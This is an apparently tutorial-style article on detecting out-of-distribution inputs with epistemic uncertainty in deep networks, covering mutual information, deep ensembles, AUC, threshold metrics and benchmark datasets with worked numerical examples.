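# Out-of-distribution detection with epistemic uncertainty in deep networks: how it is measured and what it costs

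## What is epistemic uncertainty, and why should it reveal unfamiliar inputs?

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising when an input to a machine-learning model differs in kind from the model's training data. It matters most for deep neural networks, which are functions with many layers of adjustable weights fitted to labelled examples. Such a network can be very accurate on new inputs that resemble its training data and still give a confident answer to an input that resembles none of it. One family of detectors estimates epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, and flags inputs where the estimate is high.

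### A digit classifier and a picture of a shoe

Consider a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each image the network computes ten scores $z_0, \dots, z_9$, one per digit, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax probabilities add up to one whatever the image shows, so a digit classifier shown a shoe still divides all the probability among the ten digits, with no option for "none of these". The exponentials in softmax also turn small leads in score into large leads in probability. If one digit's score exceeds nine equal rivals by 3, that digit gets a probability of 0.69, and a lead of 6 raises it to 0.98. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attributed much of the overconfidence that researchers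 had noticed to the exponential. When they fed random noise to an MNIST classifier, it gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports the confidence of a digit classifier on familiar and unfamiliar images. The network misclassified only 0.51% of test digits, and its top probability on them averaged 0.991. The average fell to 0.654 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of shoes, shirts and other clothing, and to 0.821 on handwritten letters. A single network's confidence therefore carries some information about unfamiliarity, as Hendrycks and Gimpel had also found, because it tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs. But an average of 0.82 is high for letters, since no digit label can be correct for them.

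There is a mathematical reason to expect overconfidence on inputs far from the training data. Most image networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This makes the network piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes its scores by a linear formula (plus a constant) within each. If we keep scaling up an input, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the gaps between the scores grow in proportion to the scaling, and softmax gives one class a probability that approaches 1. Hein and colleagues proved this for almost every direction, under a weak condition on the weights. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only means that the input must be scaled further to reach the same probability.

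The theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values have a maximum. To test how much this limit helps, Hein and colleagues scaled up noise images until the network was 99.9% confident, then projected them back into the valid pixel range. The network trained on MNIST was still more than 95% confident on 98.7% of them.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different one. Whether an input is OOD therefore depends on the training set. For example, a handwritten "K" is OOD for a classifier trained on handwritten digits but ID for one trained on handwritten letters.

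Researchers call OOD inputs near-OOD when they resemble the training data and far-OOD when they do not, with no sharp line between the two. For the digit network, letters are near-OOD and shoes are far-OOD, and the confidence figures above suggest that near-OOD inputs are harder to detect. In *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) follow an established choice of OOD data for networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They use the image collections SSB-hard and NINCO as near-OOD data, and nature photographs from iNaturalist and a collection of surface textures as far-OOD data.

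### Two sources of uncertainty

A digit classifier can be unsure for two different reasons. A hurriedly written digit may look like a 4 to half of all readers and a 9 to the other half, and more examples would not settle which it is. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or ambiguity in the outcome itself. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could remove it. By the working test in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021), epistemic uncertainty at an input is high when the training set held nothing like it, and falls once developers add that input to the training set and update the model. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction to risk analysis and reliability engineering in the 1990s and dates its arrival in machine learning to 2014.

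Mukhoti and colleagues point out that aleatoric uncertainty makes sense only for ID inputs. We can ask how often people would label a smudge as a 4, but there is no true frequency with which a shoe is a 4. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention rather than a property of the data, because the same variability may count as either, depending on the model class and the features the model receives. For example, the hurried 4 is irreducibly ambiguous to a network that sees only the finished image, but a recording of the pen's movement might resolve it.

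### From posterior samples to numbers

Measuring lack of knowledge requires more than a single fitted function. The Bayesian approach starts with a prior distribution over the network's weights and updates it on the training data $\mathcal{D}$. The resulting posterior distribution $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$ gives the plausibility of each setting $\theta$ of the weights after training data is taken into account. A posterior sample is one draw from this distribution, and it defines one of several functions consistent with the training data. Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a realistic deep network, so practitioners use approximations. The simplest is the deep ensemble (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*), which consists of several copies of a network trained on the same data from different random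 starting weights. Each trained copy serves as one posterior sample.

Suppose $M$ samples give the class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ for one input, and let $\bar p$ be their average. The entropy $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. It is 0 when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average, $H(\bar p)$, and it measures total uncertainty. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the single samples:

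$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;=\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when all the samples give the same probabilities. What remains after the subtraction is disagreement.

An example with two classes, "4" and "9", and two ensemble members shows what the subtraction does. Each pair in the table gives one member's probabilities for "4" and "9".

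| Input | Member A | Member B | Predictive entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 4 | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Ambiguous digit | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar shape | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Mixed case | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.611 | 0.509 | 0.102 |

The ambiguous digit and the unfamiliar shape have the same average prediction, (0.5, 0.5), so they have the same predictive entropy, 0.693 nats. On the ambiguous digit, every member predicts even odds. On the unfamiliar shape, each member gives one class a fairly high probability, but the members disagree on which class. Mutual information measures this disagreement, so it distinguishes the two inputs. In the mixed case, the members disagree about how ambiguous the input is. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating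 the two kinds of uncertainty together, also singles out this combination.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes mutual information, here 0.368, as the reduction in uncertainty about the label from knowing the model's parameters. In this example, learning which member is right would cut the entropy from 0.693 to 0.325. Paplhám and colleagues interpret the same quantity as an expected regret, the excess error of a prediction over the best possible one. If member A is right, predicting (0.5, 0.5) gives an average log loss of 0.693, while the best forecast would give 0.325. The difference is again 0.368, and by symmetry it is the same if member B is right.

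A detector that relies on predictive entropy will therefore fail to distinguish ambiguous familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A single network can even rank the unfamiliar input as safer. In the table, either member alone has an entropy of 0.325 on the unfamiliar shape and 0.693 on the ambiguous digit. Mukhoti and colleagues proved more generally that if two inputs have equal predictive entropy but different mutual information, at least one member must assign lower entropy to the input with higher mutual information. They also trained five small networks on one-dimensional data with a gap in the middle and overlapping classes further out. A single network's entropy was reliably high only where the classes overlapped, and could take almost any value in the gap. The ensemble's predictive entropy was high in both places, but its mutual information was high only in the gap.

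How much the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters depends on the data. Benchmark collections such as MNIST contain few ambiguous images, and on them predictive entropy has often detected OOD inputs better than mutual information has. Mukhoti and colleagues explain that predictive entropy measures total uncertainty, which is nearly all epistemic when aleatoric uncertainty is low everywhere. To test data with many ambiguous images, they assembled a pool with sixty ambiguous digits for every clear one and repeatedly labelled the five images with the highest uncertainty, retraining after each round. When they chose images by the entropy of a single network, test accuracy peaked at about 50%. Choosing by the mutual information of a three-network ensemble did significantly better, because it avoided images that no label could clarify.

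Mutual information is not a perfect measure of ignorance either. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) summarises objections by Wimmer and colleagues (2023), who showed, among other things, that it is not largest under complete ignorance. In the two-class case, suppose complete ignorance means that every probability of "4" between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Mutual information is then about 0.193 nats, well below the 0.368 for the two members above, even though those members make definite predictions.

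For regression, where the model predicts a number, the usual measure is variance. Let each sample predict a mean $\mu_m$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2$. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, split the total with the law of total variance:

$$\text{total variance} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

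If two networks predict 3 and 7, each with a noise variance of 1, the epistemic part is 4, the aleatoric part is 1 and the total is 5. The epistemic part, often called the posterior variance, depends only on the means. If one network predicts a value close to either 3 or 7 with equal probability and another predicts a value close to 5, both means are 5 and the posterior variance is zero, even though the predictions are very different. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) stresses that mutual information captures this kind of disagreement. According to *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), the two measures broadly agree when every sampled network predicts a bell curve of roughly the same width.

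### The argument for detection by disagreement

The case for using these numbers as an alarm rests on a short chain of premises.

1. Training forces every posterior sample to fit the training data, so the samples must nearly agree wherever those data are dense.
2. Where there are no data, nothing in training holds the samples together, and they are free to differ.
3. Disagreement between samples therefore marks distance from the training data.
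4. OOD inputs lie far from the training data, so a high level of disagreement flags them.

Roderick, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2023) say in *Generative Posterior Networks for Approximately Bayesian Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation* that ensemble members should give similar outputs where data are dense and dissimilar ones where data are sparse.

For a straight line the reasoning can be checked exactly. Suppose a modeller fits a line to $n$ points with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and no prior preference among lines. The posterior variance of the line's height at $x$ is

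$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\right)$$

With five points at $-2, -1, 0, 1, 2$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the variance is 0.2 at the centre, 0.6 at the edge of the data and 10.2 at $x = 10$. It grows because all plausible lines pass close to the data but spread apart beyond them.

The same formula also shows a weakness in the second premise. If half of the points lie near $-10$ and the other half near $10$, the variance is smallest at 0, where there are no data, because lines that fit both groups must nearly agree between them. How much functions can vary away from the data depends on the family of functions as well as on the data, and we have no comparably simple formula for deep networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues conceded in the paper that introduced deep ensembles for this purpose that it is "not obvious when and why" an ensemble should give good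 uncertainty estimates.

In experiments on small problems, epistemic uncertainty partly matches where data are scarce. Depeweg and colleagues trained a Bayesian network on 750 points clustered around $-4$, 0 and 4, with noise that varied along the line. Their epistemic estimate rose in the sparse stretches between clusters and fell where data were plentiful, while total uncertainty failed to identify the sparse stretches. In a second problem, a simulated two-dimensional system, data were scarcest in one corner of the space, but epistemic uncertainty was highest in another, where the system's behaviour was harder to learn. That is sensible if the aim is to find where the model needs more data, but it also means that disagreement measures how far the data leave the answer open, which is related to distance from the data but not identical to it.

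The samples can also share a bias. Ensemble members usually have the same architecture, training data and training procedure, which may lead them all to extrapolate in the same direction. Hein and colleagues proved that every ReLU network becomes almost certain of some class far enough from the training data. If five members are certain of different digits, mutual information is high and flags the input as unfamiliar, but if all five are certain of a 1, it is close to zero, as it would be for a perfectly clear digit. Paplhám and colleagues cite a study by Jiménez and colleagues (2026), who retrained models on many datasets drawn from a known synthetic process. The uncertainty methods they tested captured part of the variation between the retrained models but none of their shared bias.

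The samples also cannot disagree about a difference that their hidden layers have discarded. If every network in an ensemble discards colour at its first layer, the ensemble treats a red digit and a black one alike. In the extreme case, known as feature collapse, the hidden layers map unfamiliar inputs to almost the same internal representation as familiar ones. Paplhám and colleagues give a separate reason to doubt that successful detection demonstrates a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The ideal detector compares only how likely an input is under the OOD and ID distributions, regardless of the model's prediction error on that input.

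### Calibration

Users of a classifier also want it to be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among all predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues stress that calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that gives each of ten equally common digits a probability of 10% every time is perfectly calibrated but right no more often than chance. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Suppose one bin holds 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, and the only other bin holds 40 with an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.65. The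 gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$. Researchers normally compute ECE on ID test data, where every input has a correct label, so a digit classifier can have an ECE near zero and still label a shoe as a 7 with 99% confidence.

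## How is detection tested, and what does the AUC measure?

No dataset records the correct epistemic uncertainty for an input, so researchers can't check an estimate against the truth as they can check confidence against accuracy with ECE. According to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, this is why researchers judge such estimates by how well they serve practical tasks. OOD detection is one of the most common of these tasks, and Hofman and colleagues say researchers mostly use it as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty.

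### From scores to a curve

The standard test goes as follows.

1. Train a network on one dataset, such as MNIST, and keep its test images aside.
2. Choose a second dataset that shares no classes with the first, such as Fashion-MNIST.
3. Run the network on the test images of both datasets and compute an uncertainty score for each image.
4. Pick a threshold and flag every image whose score reaches it.
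5. Work out the true-positive rate, which is the share of OOD images flagged, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of ID images flagged.
6. Repeat this for every possible threshold and plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate.

The plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the AUC is the area under it. The test uses only the score to classify each input as ID or OOD, not the digit that the network predicts.

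Suppose three ID images have scores of 1, 2 and 4, and three OOD images have scores of 3, 5 and 6. As the threshold comes down, the two rates change like this:

| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 5 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The area under this curve consists of three strips, each 1/3 wide. The first has a height of 2/3 and the other two have a height of 1, so the AUC is 2/9 + 3/9 + 3/9 = 8/9, or about 0.89.

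The same calculation shows what the AUC means. The curve moves to the right only when the threshold passes the score of an ID image. With $n$ ID images, each such step has a width of $1/n$, and the height of the curve at that step is the share of OOD images with a higher score than that ID image. Adding up the strips for $n$ ID and $m$ OOD images gives

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\left[s^{\text{OOD}}_j > s^{\text{ID}}_i\right]$$

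where the bracketed term is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. (A tie counts as one half.) The AUC is therefore the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input. In the example there are nine pairs, and the only one in the wrong order is the OOD image with a score of 3 and the ID image with a score of 4.

A detector that assigns scores at random has an expected AUC of 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means OOD inputs tend to get lower scores than ID inputs. This happens more often than one might expect.

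### What the AUC leaves out

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so any increasing transformation of the scores leaves it unchanged. If $s > s'$ and $g$ is increasing, then $g(s) > g(s')$, so every pair keeps its order. Squaring the scores in the example gives 1, 4 and 16 for the ID images and 9, 25 and 36 for the OOD images, and 8 of the 9 pairs are still in the right order.

The AUC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so researchers can use it to compare scores in different units, such as an entropy and a distance. For the same reason, it cannot show whether an uncertainty estimate is the right size. A regression model whose standard deviations are all a hundred times too large has the same AUC as one whose standard deviations are correct.

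Switching to a different measure of disagreement usually changes how the inputs are ranked, and so changes the AUC. Wang and colleagues trained six kinds of model on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and used SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street, as OOD data. They computed several epistemic measures from the same sampled predictions. Averaged over the models, the AUC was 0.766 for mutual information, 0.817 for a measure of how far the samples lie from a single central prediction, and 0.830 for a measure that uses only the range of probabilities the samples give to each class. The AUC therefore depends on both the model and the measure, and a low AUC may be due to either.

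### Thresholds and false alarms

A detector in use has a single threshold, while the AUC averages over all of them, including many that nobody would choose. Imagine two detectors:

- Detector A gives 80% of OOD inputs a higher score than any ID input, and the other 20% a lower score than any ID input.
- Detector B gives every OOD input a higher score than 80% of ID inputs and a lower score than the other 20%.

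Detectors A and B both have an AUC of 0.8. But if we can tolerate false alarms on at most 5% of ID inputs, A detects 80% of the OOD inputs and B detects none.

Most papers therefore also report performance at one threshold, usually as the false-positive rate at 95% true positives. This is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of OOD inputs. Lower is better, and random scores give 95%.

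*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) points out that the measure is ambiguous. Some papers treat OOD inputs as the positive class, others treat ID inputs as positive, and a few don't specify. If ID inputs are positive, the threshold accepts 95% of them, and the false-positive rate is the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. Detector A's false-positive rate is 100% when OOD inputs are positive and 20% when ID inputs are positive, while detector B's rates are 20% and 100%. The AUC is the same under both conventions.

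Neither the AUC nor the false-positive rate depends on how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is OOD, and a detector catches 95% of OOD inputs while flagging 5% of ID inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 OOD inputs and also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ID inputs. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2%, are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

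Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of OOD inputs caught, here 95%. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives the precision-recall curve. The area under this curve, unlike the AUC, depends on how common OOD inputs are. In the example with six images, the OOD images have scores of 6, 5 and 3. Precision is 1 at thresholds of 6 and 5, and 3/4 at 3, because the detector has by then also flagged the ID image with a score of 4. The average of these three values, a standard way to estimate the area, is 0.92. If we replace each ID image with ten copies, the last value falls to 3/13 and the average to 0.74, while the AUC stays at 0.89. Random scores give an area roughly equal to the share of OOD inputs in the test. As with the false-positive rate, the area depends on which class is treated as positive, and many papers report it both ways.

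In *SDE-Net*, Kong, Sun and Zhang (2020) trained models to predict a song's release year from 90 audio features and used records from the Boston Housing dataset as OOD inputs. Their own method, which adds random noise inside the network and learns to add more of it on unfamiliar inputs, had an AUC of 0.844, but the area under its precision-recall curve was only 0.213. A deep ensemble had an AUC of 0.598 and a precision-recall area of 0.013. Methods with an AUC barely above chance had a precision-recall area of about 0.011, which suggests that only about 1% of the test inputs were housing records. When OOD inputs are that rare, most alarms would be false at most thresholds, even with an AUC of 0.844.

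### Image datasets

For years researchers tested image classifiers on a few pairs of small datasets, usually MNIST against Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, which has photographs in the same style but of a hundred other classes. Some of these pairs no longer separate good methods from better ones. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues cite a method from 2022 with an AUC of 1 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. On MNIST against SVHN, Kong and colleagues found that the top softmax probability of a single network had an AUC of 0.968, which left little room for improvement by the ensemble (0.980) or their own method (0.995). Wang and colleagues still used CIFAR-10 against SVHN and Fashion-MNIST in 2026. Their AUCs of about 0.8 are for epistemic scores alone and are averaged over models of varying quality.

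*OpenOOD* (2022), a collection of standard tests, distinguishes semantic shift, which introduces new classes, from covariate shift, which changes how the images look. A picture of a street number, for example, differs from a photograph of a cat in its class and also in its colours, background and sharpness. *OpenOOD* calls data near-OOD if they have only a semantic shift, and far-OOD if they also have an obvious covariate shift. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of shrunken photographs.

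Covariate shift can also occur without any new classes. Kong and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on SEMEION, another collection of handwritten digits, and counted its images as OOD. Their method had an AUC of 0.999, but every SEMEION image has a correct digit label, which a network might well predict. Whether flagging these images is useful depends on what the user wants to know. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), the successor to the first OpenOOD collection, includes a "full-spectrum" version of its tests that counts such images as ID, so flagging them lowers a detector's score. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) describes the sets for ImageNet: photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, each at five levels of severity; drawings and paintings of ImageNet objects; and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs.

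The main tests in *OpenOOD v1.5* use ImageNet, with its thousand classes, as ID data. The OOD sets are these:

| OOD set | Group | Content |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | 49,000 images in 980 categories from a larger version of ImageNet |
| NINCO | near | 5,879 images that people checked one by one for ImageNet classes |
| iNaturalist | far | nature photographs of species that are not ImageNet classes |
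| Textures | far | surface patterns |
| OpenImage-O | far | varied images selected from a large general collection |

The checking behind NINCO matters because OOD sets can contain ID objects by accident. If 10% of the "OOD" images actually show ImageNet classes, a perfect detector will score them like other ID images, so they will outrank an ID image only half the time. Its AUC is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and a detector with a higher AUC must be responding to something other than unfamiliar classes.

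With a thousand varied classes, it is also hard to say which new classes are near. *OpenOOD v1.5* concedes that labels alone are not enough to decide this and bases its case on results, since detectors often have a much lower AUC on the near group than on the far group. The grouping therefore partly reflects how current detectors perform. The collection also has a version with 200 ImageNet classes and the same OOD sets, so a smaller and a larger problem can be compared directly.

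The benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, an example of how researchers test detectors in 2026, uses four of these sets for its main results. The team trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. They computed the AUC of each method's epistemic score in three training runs and averaged it separately over the near and far sets.

The ideal score depends on the OOD set as well as the ID data, so a method tuned on the test's own OOD images will look better than it would on new ones. To avoid this, *OpenOOD v1.5* reserves 1,763 OpenImage-O images for choosing settings.

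### OOD sets for regression

A regression model predicts a number, so researchers can't leave out classes to use as OOD inputs and must choose those inputs another way. Kong and colleagues used a dataset on another subject, testing a model trained on songs with data about houses. This guarantees that the inputs are OOD, but it only tests for gross errors, as when a digit classifier is tested on images of shoes, and is little evidence of how well the model would detect unusual songs.

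Another way to test detection is to split one dataset by target value. In the superconductor test by Roderick and colleagues, the labelled training data had targets of 13.9 or more and the OOD data had lower ones. This checks whether a model is uncertain when the answer lies outside the range it was trained on, which may be what an engineer cares about. But splitting the targets does not always leave a gap in the inputs. If the target is $x^2$ and training uses only targets of 4 or more, the model never sees an input between −2 and 2. But if the target is almost pure noise, the split removes inputs almost at random. The ID and OOD inputs then have almost the same distribution, and no score that depends on the input alone can be expected to have an AUC much above 0.5.

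Splitting on the inputs avoids this problem. *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues, 2023) does this with eight small datasets from the UCI repository, a public archive. It sorts each dataset's rows along the first principal component, the direction in which the inputs vary most. The middle half of the rows is the "internal" part, and the two outer quarters are the "external" part. In the extrapolation test, a model trains on the internal part and has to flag the external part as OOD. In the interpolation test, it trains on the external part and has to flag the internal part, which lies in the gap between the two groups of training data.

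They compared 13 methods, including their own, MaxWEnt, which spreads a network's weight distribution as widely as possible while still fitting the training data. The table gives AUCs for a deep ensemble and for the strongest version of MaxWEnt, each with five networks.

| Dataset | Ensemble, extrapolation | MaxWEnt, extrapolation | Ensemble, interpolation | MaxWEnt, interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
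| yacht | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.775 | 0.986 |
| energy | 0.810 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| concrete | 0.784 | 0.956 | 0.608 | 0.950 |
| wine | 0.388 | 0.884 | 0.433 | 0.621 |
| power | 0.849 | 0.933 | 0.435 | 0.960 |
| naval | 0.975 | 0.996 | 0.818 | 0.984 |
| protein | 0.825 | 0.876 | 0.706 | 0.806 |
| kin8nm | 0.454 | 0.782 | 0.637 | 0.677 |
| Average | 0.759 | 0.927 | 0.676 | 0.873 |

Every method did worse on average in interpolation than in extrapolation, as the straight-line example suggests. On the power data, the ensemble's AUC was 0.849 in extrapolation but 0.435 in interpolation, with the same rows and the same kind of network. Another ensemble method, which trains its members to differ at random points in the input space, had an AUC of 0.178 in the same interpolation test, so it was usually less uncertain about inputs in the gap than about familiar ones.

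The score in all 13 methods was total variance, which adds the noise that the networks predict to their disagreement. An AUC below 0.5 could therefore mean that the networks predicted less noise in the OOD region, even if they disagreed more there. De Mathelin and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, so small differences on single datasets mean little. Finally, the split moves the inputs along only one direction. Many OOD rows are just across the cut from training rows and may resemble them in every other respect, so the test measures whether a method detects an unusual value of one combination of features, not how it would respond to a new combination of ordinary values.

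The third approach is to change the physical conditions under which the data are collected. De Mathelin and colleagues also trained networks to count vehicles in traffic-camera images. With five cameras for training and five others as OOD data, the ensemble was no better than random, with an AUC of 0.521 and a false-positive rate at 95% of 98%. The strongest version of MaxWEnt had an AUC of 0.969 and a false-positive rate of 15%. But they observe that a user might reasonably want the network to count correctly with a new camera, which would make an alarm a nuisance. Two of their other shifts, a bus that blocks much of the view and raindrops on the lens, make counting hard even for a person. The ensemble did better on these, with AUCs of 0.779 and 0.775.

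Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a graded series of shifts for a surrogate, a network that stands in for an expensive simulation. Theirs predicts how a fluid moves at the molecular scale, and they trained it on the swirls that form behind a cylinder in a stream. The mildest shift moves to a distant region of the same flow, where the swirls have weakened. The next is Couette flow, in which the fluid between two plates moves in an orderly way, with a velocity that changes linearly from one plate to the other. The last consists of random numbers in a similar range. They tested five methods on the part of the surrogate that compresses and reconstructs the flow, with these AUCs:

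| Method | Distant region | Couette flow | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process (uncertainty grows with distance from training data) | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Deep ensemble of six networks | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Evidential network (outputs its own uncertainty in a single pass) | 0.615 | 0.718 | 0.783 |
| Monte Carlo dropout (switches off random neurons at test time) | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.649 |
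| Laplace approximation (bell-shaped posterior around the trained weights) | 0.485 | 0.004 | 0.683 |

The Laplace score separates Couette flow from in-distribution data almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. Reversing the score would give an AUC of 0.996, but a user would already need Couette data to know to reverse it, and the reversed score would do worse than chance on random numbers.

The Gaussian process's success should be discounted somewhat, because Ebert and colleagues chose its settings to maximise the separation between ID and OOD data and used only five simulation runs per dataset. Even so, the study tests whether a score rises when the physics changes, which splitting a table of data cannot do. It doesn't establish whether flagging those changes is useful. The Gaussian process gave Couette flow a higher uncertainty than random numbers, and Ebert and colleagues warn that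 it may flag simple flows that the surrogate can handle. Flagging Couette flow counts fully towards the AUC even if the surrogate predicts that flow well.

The AUC can also drop for reasons unrelated to the shift. When Ebert and colleagues added the part of the surrogate that predicts the next time step, the ensemble's AUCs fell to 0.541, 0.574 and 0.720. They had trained all the time-step networks on the output of a single compression network, then paired them with other compression networks. This mismatch probably made the ensemble members disagree on familiar flows as well as new ones.

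It is unclear whether OOD detection is harder in regression than in classification. Kong and colleagues thought regression was harder because its outputs have no bounds. De Mathelin and colleagues concluded that classification was harder, based on small synthetic problems where the function that turns scores into probabilities mapped very different large outputs to nearly the same probability. Both comparisons used different OOD sets for the two tasks, so we can't tell whether a difference in difficulty came from the task or the set.

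### One threshold for every OOD set

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to how these tests handle the threshold. Researchers normally compute each measure separately for each OOD set, so when OOD inputs are the positive class, even the false-positive rate at 95% implies a different threshold for SVHN than for CIFAR-100. A deployed system has to use one threshold for all inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend setting it with ID data, or with an OOD set reserved for the purpose, and keeping it fixed.

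They also argue that a detector should leave a wide margin for error in choosing the threshold. Suppose one detector gives all ID inputs a score near 0.1 and all OOD inputs a score near 0.9, while another gives them 0.50 and 0.51. Both have an AUC of 1, but a small mistake in the second detector's threshold would ruin it. To capture this difference they propose the area under the threshold curve, or AUTC. It requires scores between 0 and 1. One plots the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate (the share of OOD inputs missed) against the threshold, and averages the areas under the two curves:

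$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{\text{AUFPR} + \text{AUFNR}}{2}$$

A value of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is what an uninformative detector gets. The formula has a simple interpretation. For a score between 0 and 1, the area under the curve showing the share of inputs above each threshold equals the average score. AUFPR is therefore the mean ID score, $\bar s_{\text{ID}}$, and AUFNR is one minus the mean OOD score, so that

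$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 - (\bar s_{\text{OOD}} - \bar s_{\text{ID}})}{2}$$

In other words, the AUTC measures the gap between the two mean scores.

To demonstrate this, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared two detectors trained on CIFAR-10. ODIN uses an ordinary trained network. It slightly perturbs the input, rescales the network's outputs and takes the top softmax probability as its score. SNGP has hidden layers that roughly preserve distances between inputs, followed by an approximate Gaussian process. The OOD sets were Tiny ImageNet, LSUN (photographs of scenes) and SVHN.

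| Measure | Detector | Tiny ImageNet | LSUN | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC (higher is better) | ODIN | 0.991 | 0.979 | 0.899 |
| | SNGP | 0.974 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| AUTC (lower is better) | ODIN | 0.336 | 0.352 | 0.404 |
| | SNGP | 0.264 | 0.161 | 0.183 |
| OOD inputs missed at 5% false alarms | ODIN | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| | SNGP | 14.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The SVHN column supports the complaint about thresholds. Despite an AUC of 0.899, ODIN misses half of the house numbers when its threshold allows 5% false alarms and is set without any knowledge of SVHN. A threshold fitted to SVHN would reduce the misses to 18.5%, but it would also raise false alarms to 18.5% of the ID images.

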